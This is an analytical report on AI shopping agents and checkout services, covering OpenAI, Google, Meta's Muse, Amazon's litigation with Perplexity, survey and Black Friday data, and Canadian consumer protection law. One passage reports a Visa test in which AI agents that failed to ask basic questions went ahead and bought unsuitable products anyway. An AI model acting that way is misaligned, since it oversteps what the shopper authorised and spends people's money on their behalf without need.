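OpenAI announced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, more than four months before Google began direct checkout in the United States. American ChatGPT users could buy single items from Etsy sellers, and Shopify merchants were to follow. ChatGPT passed the order to the retailer, which charged the buyer and shipped the product. Retailers paid OpenAI a fee on each completed sale, reported in January 2026 as 4 per cent for Shopify merchants.

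In March 2026, OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been as flexible as it wanted, so it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. It did not say whether retailers, shoppers or OpenAI itself had found the service too limited. It is also unclear whether the 4 per cent fee applies to any sales now. Canadians lost nothing in the change because they never had Instant Checkout.

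Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* includes a speculative scenario in which Instant Checkout could return as a button for buying from Amazon, now that OpenAI and Amazon are partners. That would be a sharp change for Amazon, which was trying to keep ChatGPT out in late 2025. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had barred the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites.

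OpenAI also offers personal agents, called Dots, that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. What a Dot can buy therefore depends mainly on the user's accounts, whereas direct checkout works only with participating retailers. A Dot could fail at a shop that blocks AI agents, and it is unclear how well purchases through Dots work for Canadians. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December, Fortune reported, opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

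Google could run into the same difficulties that OpenAI did with Instant Checkout. It starts with some advantages, because many retailers already send it their product listings and many shoppers already have a card saved in Google Wallet. These make a sale easier to set up, but people still may not want to pay inside a chatbot.

### Can a retailer support both standards?

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the standard behind Instant Checkout. Like UCP, it is open for other companies to use. Orders also work in much the same way under both, with the shop running the checkout session and charging the card.

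The main technical difference between the original versions of UCP and ACP is how an AI service and a shop connect. UCP matches their published profiles. Under the first version of ACP, the shop instead arranged the connection with OpenAI, sent it a file of products and built a fixed set of checkout functions for ChatGPT to use. A shop that only wanted to sell through ChatGPT therefore had less to negotiate. UCP's approach is more useful to a shop that expects orders from many AI services with different abilities. Both standards have changed since, so the difference may now be smaller.

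Instant Checkout and direct checkout also handle cards differently. If the Ottawa shopper had been able to buy the C$144.64 jacket through Instant Checkout, ChatGPT would have sent the card details to the shop's payment processor, along with limits such as the shop's identity, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor would have returned a token for ChatGPT to pass to the shop. In direct checkout, Google Pay creates the token.

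A retailer can support both standards, because each sends orders to the same stock and payment systems. Shopify has connected its merchants to both Google and ChatGPT, so a small clothing shop that uses its software doesn't have to learn either standard. A department store with its own software would have to build and maintain two connections, and OpenAI's retreat gives it less reason to build the one to ChatGPT.

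An AI service can use UCP without having its own checkout. According to Shopify's developer guide *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP*, most AI agents send the buyer to the merchant's site to finish the purchase. The agent can first fill a cart, add the buyer's email address, and label the link so that the merchant knows where the buyer came from. Only agents that Shopify treats as eligible can place the order themselves. Direct checkout is therefore unusual among services that use UCP, and ChatGPT's approach since March is closer to the norm.

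### Muse and shops that haven't agreed

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported. Muse can research products, compare prices and buy on a shop's website. Meta says Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026).

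That approval step is similar to pressing "Pay with GPay" for the shopper, but the two services are very different for the shop. Simons chose to receive orders from Google and can recognise them, whereas a shop that has no arrangement with Meta may not be able to tell whether a visitor is a person or Muse.

Amazon objected within weeks and asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta declined, and on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking the agent. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

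Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, collects data from customers' accounts and appears to store their login details. Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta puts them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since Meta's statement is about what the agent can see and Amazon objects to Meta storing them at all.

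Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. It told Business Insider that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through AI services, told Modern Retail in 2025 that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

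An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. That principle is reasonable, but it also applies to Amazon, because Buy for Me orders from other companies' shops. By Amazon's own reasoning, a small retailer should be able to refuse orders from Amazon's agent.

The reports about the block concern Amazon.com, and it is unclear whether Amazon also blocks Muse on Amazon.ca. When direct checkout launched in Canada, Quintet mentioned the block and suggested that Google could avoid such trouble by working with shops directly. This seems right, since a retailer that has asked to join has little reason to block the orders. But it also limits Google to a much shorter list of shops, while Muse can at least try to buy from small shops that don't use UCP.

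Walmart is preparing a compromise that would let outside agents shop there under Walmart's own rules. On 21 October it said it was building the Walmart Agent Gateway, starting with a test version for companies and developers. It also planned to introduce Agent Profiles in November, which would let shoppers either approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. An agent with a spending limit could buy some things without asking each time, which goes further than direct checkout.

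### Amazon's case against Perplexity

American courts are already considering whether a shop can use the law to keep out an agent like Muse. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for the user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone.

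Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal anti-hacking law that covers people who intentionally access a protected computer without permission, and on a similar California law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had set a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and the company Power Ventures. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a website can withdraw another company's access even if users have willingly given that company their passwords.

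In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the court's description of how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

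The judges wrote that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They disagreed with the argument, which Amazon could make, that Perplexity was operating the site from a distance. Ravia and Hammer (2026) add in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person". This reasoning seems to avoid the 2016 precedent, because whether Amazon had withdrawn its permission matters less if Perplexity never accessed its computers.

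The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on those two claims, so Perplexity has not won the case. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and sent the case back to the district court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon tried again to change the result, but the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September.

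Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The August ruling depends on how Comet works, so if Amazon can prove that the court had the wrong facts, Perplexity could lose some of the protection it gained.

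The switch to contract law also makes the case more relevant to Muse. Amazon's customers agree to its Conditions of Use, so Amazon can argue that sending an agent breaks that agreement, even if it isn't hacking. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on that argument. Its August decision doesn't require Amazon to make its site work with AI agents, so Amazon could block Muse the following month without winning in court.

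## Do shoppers want to buy through an AI?

Many people want an AI's help in choosing what to buy, but far fewer have bought anything through one. The figure Google uses for Canada describes people who want help. Toneguzzi reports that Google and the polling firm Angus Reid surveyed 1,057 Canadians in October 2026 and found that 59 per cent of holiday shoppers planned to use an AI tool to help them shop.

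Someone who asks ChatGPT for gift ideas and then buys the gift at a mall fits that description, as does someone who compares prices with an AI and orders from the shop's website. A random sample of 1,057 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the number could be quite accurate and still not measure demand for direct checkout. Google also has an interest in the result, because it wants more retailers to join.

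In *The Use of AI Agents for Holiday Shopping* (Toneguzzi, 2026), Canadian retail analyst Bruce Winder expects these shoppers to use AI for search, discovery and price comparison, and only "in some cases" to buy. He adds that consumers still have questions about accuracy, trust and privacy.

Interest has probably grown since 2025, though not necessarily by the 16 points between this number and that year's 43 per cent. Google's *Are you ready for Canada’s first AI-powered holiday season?* gives the earlier figure, from an Angus Reid survey of 1,017 people that Google commissioned. It was the share who planned to use AI to help them "decide and research" their purchases, which is narrower than using it to help them shop.

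NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, for the finding that 59 per cent of American consumers planned to use AI for their winter shopping. This figure comes from a separate survey. It matches Google's figure by coincidence and doesn't confirm it.

### Would people let an AI handle the payment?

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of US adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions for them. The figures come from a Visa survey, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Next Web. Visa earns money from card payments and promotes its own system for identifying AI agents to shops, so it has a reason to publicise both the interest and the distrust.

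Visa also tested whether the distrust is reasonable. It gave 22 AI agents 15 shopping tasks each, involving a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. In only 57 per cent of the attempts did the agent make a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Some agents failed to ask basic questions, such as whether the television had to work well for games. In 54 per cent of the failed attempts, or about 23 per cent of all attempts, the agent decided to buy something anyway.

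Visa's test involved no real money. A shopper using direct checkout could reject an obviously bad television but might miss a technical problem that the AI should have asked about.

Global Payments, which sells payment technology to merchants, published a more optimistic survey in November. *AI agents expected to account for 15% of consumer purchases* (Toneguzzi, 2026) reports that Americans expect agents to handle 15 per cent of their purchases within five years, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. The figure is people's guess about their own shopping, although the headline makes it sound like a market forecast.

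An agent's share of purchases can also be much larger than its share of spending. Suppose someone makes 100 purchases a year and lets an agent handle 15, at $20 each. If the other 85 cost $60 each, the agent handles 15 per cent of the purchases but less than 6 per cent of the spending.

Global Payments also asked about purchases of up to US$50. The share of people comfortable with an AI buying cinema tickets rose from 32 to 82 per cent in a year, and for meal delivery or pickup it rose from 30 to 78 per cent. But the same study found that only 45 per cent had used or would consider using an AI shopping agent, which seems inconsistent with those figures. One possible explanation is that the company asked the comfort questions only of people already open to the idea. The C$128 jacket from the earlier example is also well above the US$50 limit.

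| What people said | Share | Country | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to use an AI tool to help with holiday shopping | 59% of holiday shoppers | Canada | Google and Angus Reid |
| Have used AI for a shopping task | 54% of adults | US | Visa |
| Have used or would consider an AI shopping agent | 45% | US | Global Payments |
| Trust AI to handle transactions | 23% of adults | US | Visa |

None of these questions fits direct checkout very well. Asking whether people use AI for shopping tasks is too broad, since it counts people who buy elsewhere. Asking whether they trust AI with transactions may be too strict, because some people who would never let an agent spend their money might be happy to approve an order in Gemini themselves. A better survey would show Canadians a product in Gemini and ask whether they would rather pay there or on the shop's website.

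### What happened on Black Friday 2026

Reports about AI and holiday shopping use three different measures, which Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) distinguishes. AI-referred traffic counts people who click from an AI service to a shop. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are orders placed by an AI agent.

The widely reported growth in AI shopping is mostly growth in visits to retailers' sites. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91 per cent from the previous Cyber Monday. On Black Friday they doubled from a year earlier, according to Adobe data in a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Adobe数据显示，美国黑五线上消费额达131亿美元创新高，AI来源流量同比翻倍* (2026).

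On Cyber Monday, visits from AI services were also 72 per cent more likely to lead to a purchase than other visits, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. If 30 out of 1,000 ordinary visits ended in a sale, about 52 out of 1,000 visits from AI would. Part of this difference is probably due to who clicks, because a person who has already compared four coffee machines in Gemini is closer to buying one than a person who taps an advertisement on social media.

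Adobe counts people who follow a link and buy on the retailer's website. Someone who pays inside Gemini never makes that visit, so Adobe's figures don't cover direct checkout. If direct checkout became popular, AI traffic could grow more slowly.

The traffic from AI is also small. An analysis by the consulting firm Bain, cited by Wahba, found that AI assistants account for less than 1 per cent of visits to retailers' websites. Adobe found that on Cyber Monday, visits from AI brought in 103 per cent more revenue on average than other visits. If both findings applied to the same shops, visits from AI would bring in at most about 2 per cent of their online revenue.

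Salesforce, a business software company, produces much larger numbers because it counts sales that AI influences. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of Cyber Week sales worldwide, or 21 per cent of the total, according to 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026). After the event, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, though they could have completed their purchases anywhere.

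Orders placed by agents were far rarer. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025. The agent orders equal about 0.05% of that total, and their true share is lower if Stripe's business has grown since.

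*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agentic orders at about one in 6,150. Stripe's numbers give a similar rate. At Forter's average of $218 per agentic order, $20 million is about 92,000 orders. Stripe handled 578 million transactions over the 2025 weekend, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*, so about one in 6,300 would be agentic.

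凤凰网 gives a much higher figure, 0.4 per cent of online transactions worldwide, but doesn't name who measured it, which makes it harder to check. It also puts agents' share of the money spent at 0.2 per cent, which would make their orders half the average size. Forter found that agentic orders were more than twice as large as the $98 that people spent when they bought directly, so the two sources must be counting different kinds of order.

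| What was counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from AI to US retail sites on Cyber Monday | Up 91% in a year | Adobe |
| Worldwide Cyber Week sales influenced by AI | 21% (forecast) | 钛媒体, citing Salesforce |
| Agents' orders recorded by Stripe | $20 million | Landymore |
| Agents' share of orders | One in 6,150 | Manic |
| Agents' share of online transactions worldwide | One in 250 | 凤凰网 |

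A small share is normal for something so new. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called it "a three-month-old technology" and said people who use it seem to be coming back. Many repeat orders would be better evidence of demand than one weekend's total, since a first order can come from curiosity.

### How many of these orders came through Google?

Of these figures, Forter's come closest to measuring direct checkout. The company helps shops detect fraud and identifies which AI service placed each order on its network. In the week of 23 November, Google accounted for 2 per cent of orders placed by AI agents, compared with 53 per cent for Muse, 19 per cent for xAI's Grok and 18 per cent for ChatGPT. Google's orders came through UCP and averaged $116, about half the average for all agents.

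Google's low share does not mean Canadians have rejected direct checkout. Forter's network is global and includes only shops that are its customers, so Google's share would be low if few of them used UCP. Canadians had also had the feature for less than a month, and few sellers offered it.

Forter's data suggests that people value a wide choice of shops. In the week of 7 September, shortly before Muse appeared on the network, about 85 per cent of orders placed by AI agents came through standards such as UCP. By late November that share had fallen to 20 per cent, and agents placed the rest on shops' ordinary web pages. Muse can try to buy from almost any shop that doesn't block it. But Meta also signed up millions of people quickly, so the change may reflect Muse's popularity as much as the range of shops it can try.

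About a quarter of the people who had signed up for Muse in the United States and Canada in its first six weeks had shopped with it, and the average order was about $200, 凤凰网 reports. That report doesn't give a separate figure for Canada.

Target, which sells through Google in the United States, told investors in November that agentic shopping still produced only a small amount of its sales, according to Wahba. Walmart reported that users of its Sparky assistant spent 35 per cent more per order than the average customer, but Sparky is Walmart's own assistant, so the figure doesn't show whether the same people would spend more, or buy at all, in another company's chatbot.

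Canada's holiday sales don't show whether shoppers want to buy through an AI either. *Canadian Online Sales Surge 8.9% on Cyber Monday* (Rivett, 2026) reports Salesforce's estimate of growth in all Canadian online sales, but the AI trends it covers are global. Shopify's sales rose 24 per cent over the weekend, and *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026) links the rise partly to AI. Many things affect a total like that, so it doesn't show how much direct checkout added.

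### Do fewer steps mean fewer abandoned carts?

Adobe's data allows a rough check on part of Google's argument about abandoned carts, because it covers both adding products to a cart and buying them. On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI services were 67 per cent more likely than others to add something to a cart and 72 per cent more likely to buy. In September, the figures were 53 and 90 per cent (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*).

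The table applies those percentages to an invented shop where 100 of every 1,000 ordinary visitors fill a cart and 30 of them buy. It assumes that every buyer uses the cart.

| Visitors | Fill a cart | Buy | Carts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from other sources | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| 1,000 from AI, September | 153 | 57 | 63% |
| 1,000 from AI, Cyber Monday | 167 | 52 | 69% |

On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI abandoned their carts almost as often as everyone else. They bought more because more of them found something they wanted. In September they also abandoned their carts less often than other visitors, but most of their advantage still came from the steps before adding an item to the cart.

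All of these people used the shops' ordinary checkouts, so an AI can increase sales without taking the payment. Google shouldn't credit direct checkout with gains that come from better product advice. A faster checkout could still recover some of the many abandoned carts in the example, but only where shoppers left because paying was too much trouble. It wouldn't win back those who were checking the delivery charge, comparing two shops or waiting for a discount.

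Cart abandonment is also a misleading way to judge a "Buy" button, because it can fall even when sales do too. Suppose 1,000 people see a jacket in Gemini with a link to the shop. One hundred put it in the shop's cart and 30 buy it, so 70 per cent of the carts are abandoned. Another 1,000 people see a "Buy" button instead. Only 40 press it, because the others realise it leads straight to payment, and 28 complete the order. Abandonment is now 30 per cent, but the shop has sold 28 jackets instead of 30.

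### What would a fair trial measure?

Google could run a fair trial by randomly showing half of its eligible users a "Buy" button and a link to the shop, and the other half only the link. The trial would compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the button. Comparing only people who pressed "Buy" with people who clicked the link would not work, because those who pressed "Buy" may have been keener to buy from the start.

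A retailer can't run this trial alone, since Google decides what each person sees. The product-by-product test described earlier could mislead the retailer, because shoppers may switch from jackets without a checkout button to jackets with one. Sales of the jackets with the button would then rise, even though the shop sold no more jackets overall.

The trial should then count everything each group bought from the retailer over the next month or two, in Gemini, on its website or in its stores. This is difficult. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who discovers a retailer through an AI agent and buys somewhere else. Google and the retailer would have to match their records, with the shoppers' permission.

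If people buy more quickly but return more of what they buy, the extra sales may be worth little to Simons. Direct checkout may have brought Simons new regular customers if shoppers buy there again without another prompt from Gemini. Results for English and French speakers should be reported separately because of Google's language rule for AI Mode.

Such a trial would need a lot of shoppers. Suppose 3 per cent of people buy when they see only a link, and the button raises this to 3.3 per cent. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the gap between them:

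```
people in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²
                     = 16 × 0.0315 × 0.9685 / 0.003²
                     ≈ 54,000
```

That is about 108,000 people in total for a 10 per cent increase in sales, which would matter to any retailer. lululemon or Shoppers Drug Mart might reach that many in Gemini fairly soon. A small Shopify merchant probably wouldn't, so it would have to rely on Google to combine results from many shops.

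## What protects a Canadian buyer?

A Canadian who buys a jacket through direct checkout has mostly the same rights against the shop as someone who orders from the shop's own website. Those rights come mainly from provincial consumer law, most of which predates AI shopping. The law is much less clear about Google's responsibility when Gemini gives the buyer wrong information.

| Problem | Whom to contact first | Main protection for an Ontario buyer | What is unsettled |
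|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel never arrives | The shop | Right to cancel if delivery is more than 30 days late | Who bears the loss if tracking shows a delivery |
| The buyer wants to return the item | The shop | The shop's own return policy | Whether Google's checkout shows that policy clearly enough |
| Someone charges the card without permission | The card issuer | C$50 limit on liability for credit cards | How to prove who pressed "Pay with GPay" |
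| The AI described the product wrongly | The shop | Right to undo a sale that followed a false claim | Whether Google is liable too |

### What follows from the retailer being the seller

As seller of record, the retailer has to deliver the jacket, handle returns and charge sales tax. The tax rate depends on where the jacket is going, so the C$128 jacket costs C$134.40 with tax in Alberta, C$144.64 in Ontario and C$147.17 in Quebec. A Shopify merchant with taxable sales of C$30,000 or less over a year generally doesn't have to charge the federal tax. A full refund should include the tax.

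Consumer law may still apply to Google even though the retailer is the seller. Under Ontario's *Consumer Protection Act, 2002*, a "supplier" can be the seller, the seller's agent or anyone who claims to be either. Courts must also consider the "real substance" of a transaction under the Act. Google can argue that it only connects buyers with shops. A buyer could answer that Google runs the checkout and tells people that Gemini "makes the purchase for you". No Canadian court is known to have ruled on this point.

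Buyers can't lose their rights under the Act by accepting a company's terms. Even if the terms require private arbitration for all disputes, an Ontario buyer can still sue under the Act.

Ontario passed a replacement for this law in December 2023, according to the law firm Cassels in *Bill 142, Ontario's New Consumer Protection Legislation, Has Passed*. The government had not brought it into force by June 2026. Other provinces have their own versions. British Columbia's newly amended rules on consumer contracts were in effect by August 2026, Jerome (2026) reports in *Amendments to B.C.'s Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act*. Nova Scotia's rules cover online purchases of $50 or more and let buyers have card charges reversed after a valid cancellation, according to the Legal Information Society of Nova Scotia.

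### What the shop must disclose before the purchase

Ontario's rules for online sales apply when the price is more than $50 before tax and either the buyer or the seller is in Ontario. Steps to Justice's public guide *I bought something online. Can I cancel my order or return it?* explains that people usually enter the contract at the last step that lets the seller charge them. In direct checkout, that step is probably pressing "Pay with GPay".

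Before then, the shop has to tell the buyer who is selling the jacket, what it costs and when it will arrive. Legal Line, a legal information service, also lists the currency, the payment terms and any rights to a refund or exchange. The shop must also give the buyer a clear chance to accept or decline the contract and to correct mistakes, such as an old address.

Google's review screen seems designed to give buyers that chance, but the shop has the legal duty to provide it, even though it doesn't fully control the screen. If Google's software failed to show the delivery date, the buyer could probably cancel the contract with the shop, even if the shop had supplied the date correctly.

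It is unclear whether a link to the shop's terms is enough. Ontario's Act requires the shop to ensure that the buyer "has accessed" the information and can save and print it. A buyer who never opened the link could argue that the checkout didn't meet that requirement.

The shop must then send a copy of the contract within 15 days. A confirmation email can serve as the copy if it includes all the required details. The deadlines for cancelling, which CLEO's *Online, telephone, and mail-order shopping* sets out along with the Act, depend on what went wrong:

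| What the shop did wrong | Ontario buyer's deadline to cancel |
|---|---|
| Left out information before the sale, or gave no chance to correct errors | 7 days after receiving the copy |
| Sent no copy within 15 days, or an incomplete one | 30 days after the purchase |
| Made a false claim or used another unfair practice | One year after the purchase |
| Is more than 30 days late with the delivery | None, unless the buyer agrees to accept late delivery |

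Quebec has similar rules for "distance contracts" in sections 54.1 to 54.16 of its Consumer Protection Act. The merchant must also disclose the main terms first, and the same 7-day and 30-day periods apply. Quebec law treats the contract as made at the buyer's address, which helps a Montréal buyer whose seller is in another province.

To cancel in Quebec, the buyer only has to send the merchant a notice that gives the reason. Éducaloi, a legal information organisation, recommends a method that proves the buyer sent it, such as registered mail. The notice also cancels anything bought along with the product, such as an extended warranty.

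### If the parcel never arrives

Suppose the Ottawa buyer orders the jacket on 1 December and the shop promises delivery by 10 December. If it doesn't arrive, they should first ask the shop what happened, because the shop chose the courier and can send another jacket. If the jacket still hasn't arrived by 9 January, 30 days after the promised date, the buyer can cancel. If the shop had given no delivery date, the buyer could cancel after 31 December.

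Once the shop receives the cancellation, it has 15 days to refund the money. A shop that receives it on 10 January must pay by 25 January. If it doesn't, section 99 of Ontario's Act lets the buyer ask the credit card issuer to reverse the charge. The buyer must make that request in writing within 60 days, in this case by 26 March. The issuer must either reverse the charge or investigate and explain why the buyer isn't entitled to the money.

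Quebec also gives merchants 15 days to refund and buyers another 60 days to go to the card issuer. If the buyer's request is valid, the issuer has to reverse the charge within 90 days or two billing periods, whichever is shorter. These legal rights cover credit cards, so a buyer with a debit card in Google Wallet has to rely on the bank's own dispute process.

Ontario's late-delivery rule has the same $50 threshold as its disclosure rules, so it protects someone who buys a C$128 jacket but not someone who orders C$20 of shampoo from Shoppers Drug Mart. If the shampoo is late, the buyer can still ask for a refund, because the shop has broken an ordinary contract, and can dispute the charge under the card's rules.

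A dispute is harder to resolve when tracking shows "Delivered to front door" but the parcel isn't there. Ontario's Act counts an attempted delivery as a delivery if the buyer refused it, or if the buyer had reasonable notice and nobody was home. The Act doesn't mention parcels stolen from a porch. A tracking message is evidence that the courier came, but the shop and the buyer may still disagree about whether the shop delivered the jacket.

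### If the buyer wants to return the item

An Ontario buyer has no general legal right to return a jacket just because they dislike its colour. The province gives people a cooling-off period for some contracts, including those signed with door-to-door salespeople, according to the Government of Ontario's *Your rights under the Consumer Protection Act*. Ordinary online purchases have no cooling-off period, so the buyer depends on the shop's return policy.

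The retailer's usual return policy should apply to direct checkout, but Google doesn't promise in its instructions that a Simons store will take back a coat bought in Gemini. A buyer who wants to return something in person should ask the store first. Refunds go to the original payment method, according to Google's *Pay on an app or website*.

The buyer has stronger rights if the jacket is defective. Sellers in Ontario can't use their terms to remove the basic guarantees that come with a sale of goods, so a "final sale" notice doesn't stop a buyer from complaining about a broken zip. According to the Government of Ontario's *Your rights when signing or cancelling a contract*, if the buyer cancels under one of Ontario's legal rights, any financing arranged with the purchase ends too. That would matter if Google offered instalment payments in Canada. It already offers them on some purchases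 in Gemini and AI Mode, but it doesn't list the regions.

### If the charge is wrong or unauthorised

If a shop charges a buyer twice for an order they placed, Google advises contacting the shop first, then the bank or card issuer if the shop doesn't help. If a stranger used the buyer's account, the buyer should call the card issuer at once and secure the Google account, because the stranger could order from other shops in the meantime.

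Federal banking law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to C$50, unless the customer was grossly negligent. Many card companies promise not to charge the customer anything for it. An encrypted payment token makes the card number harder to steal, but it doesn't stop someone from using an unlocked laptop to press "Pay with GPay".

That kind of case could be hard to prove. The shop's record would show a valid order to the buyer's address, and Google's would show that someone approved it from the buyer's account. Neither would necessarily show whether the buyer or a teenage son pressed the button. If it was the son, the issuer might also ask whether the buyer had let him use the account.

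Ontario also protects buyers who are charged for goods they didn't order. If a software fault causes a shop to send a second jacket and charge for it, the buyer doesn't have to pay for it and has a year to demand the money back. Under the Act, payment alone doesn't prove that the buyer asked for the extra jacket.

### If the AI described the product wrongly

Suppose Gemini tells the Ottawa shopper that the jacket is waterproof, but it leaks in the rain. The shop is still the best place to start, because it has the money and may give a refund without an argument. If it refuses, it is still responsible if its listing called the jacket waterproof, but if the listing called it "water-resistant" and the mistake was Gemini's, the shop can say that it never made the claim.

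AI Mode's doubtful claim about a Canadian-made mascara, which Patterson reported, shows that this is a realistic problem.

The best-known Canadian case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

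Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- the information was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had been negligent in giving it
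- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

Air Canada owned the website, ran the chatbot and sold the ticket, whereas with the jacket, Google runs the chatbot and another company makes the sale. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a seller is liable for another company's AI, or whether an AI company owes a duty of care to someone who buys from another business. Google could also argue that it was unreasonable to rely on Gemini when the shop's own description was available. Tribunal decisions don't bind courts, so a judge in Ontario could reach a different result.

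Ontario's Act may give the Ottawa buyer a better argument. It forbids any "person", not only a seller, from making a false claim about the goods' qualities. A buyer who enters a contract after such a claim can cancel it by giving notice within a year. Read literally, this lets the buyer cancel the sale because of Google's mistake, even if the shop did nothing wrong. The Act also makes whoever made the false claim jointly liable with the seller for what the buyer is owed.

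Google's best defence may be an exception for people who publish someone else's claim in good faith in the ordinary course of business. That exception fits if Gemini repeated a shop's false listing, but fits badly if Gemini changed "water-resistant" to "waterproof", because the shop never made the claim that Google published.

Under Quebec law, goods must match the statements that the merchant or manufacturer makes about them, and a merchant is also bound by what its representative tells a buyer. A representative can be anyone the merchant has given people good reason to think is acting for it. A court would have to decide whether a "Buy" button for Simons coats gives shoppers good reason to think that Gemini is acting for Simons.

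Google's 2024 general terms of service promised reasonable skill and care but made no other commitment about the content of its services, except where the law requires one. Google tells Americans to contact the merchant if they have a problem with direct checkout or if its older agentic checkout buys the wrong product. Those instructions can't remove buyers' rights under Ontario's Act.

A buyer who relies on a claim from Gemini should take a screenshot of it before paying. Gemini may answer the same question differently the next day, and in a dispute, a buyer without a record would have only their memory to set against the shop's listing.

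### What Google and the shop learn about the buyer

Google sees the buyer's conversation before the purchase, while the shop sees only the order. Buyers who link a shop's loyalty programme to their Google account, where available, allow Google to see their loyalty information and manage their orders.

This difference matters most at a pharmacy. Someone who asks Gemini which pregnancy test works earliest, or what to put on a child's eczema, has told Google something about their family's health even if they buy nothing. Shoppers Drug Mart learns only what the person orders.

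In 2014, Canada's Privacy Commissioner upheld a complaint against Google from a man who had searched for devices to treat sleep apnea and then saw advertisements for them on unrelated websites. The Commissioner found that Google had used sensitive health information for advertising without proper consent, and Google agreed to tighten its checks on advertisers. The case shows that Canadian privacy law can treat an interest in a health product as sensitive, though it isn't evidence that Google uses Gemini purchases to target advertising.

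The main federal privacy law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). It requires companies to get meaningful consent, usually express consent for sensitive information, and to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. A company also can't make people agree to more collection than a service needs. It is unclear whether the Gemini app meets this last rule, because buyers have to keep "History" switched on. Google may need some record of a chat to complete an order, but it is less obvious why it needs to keep other chats.

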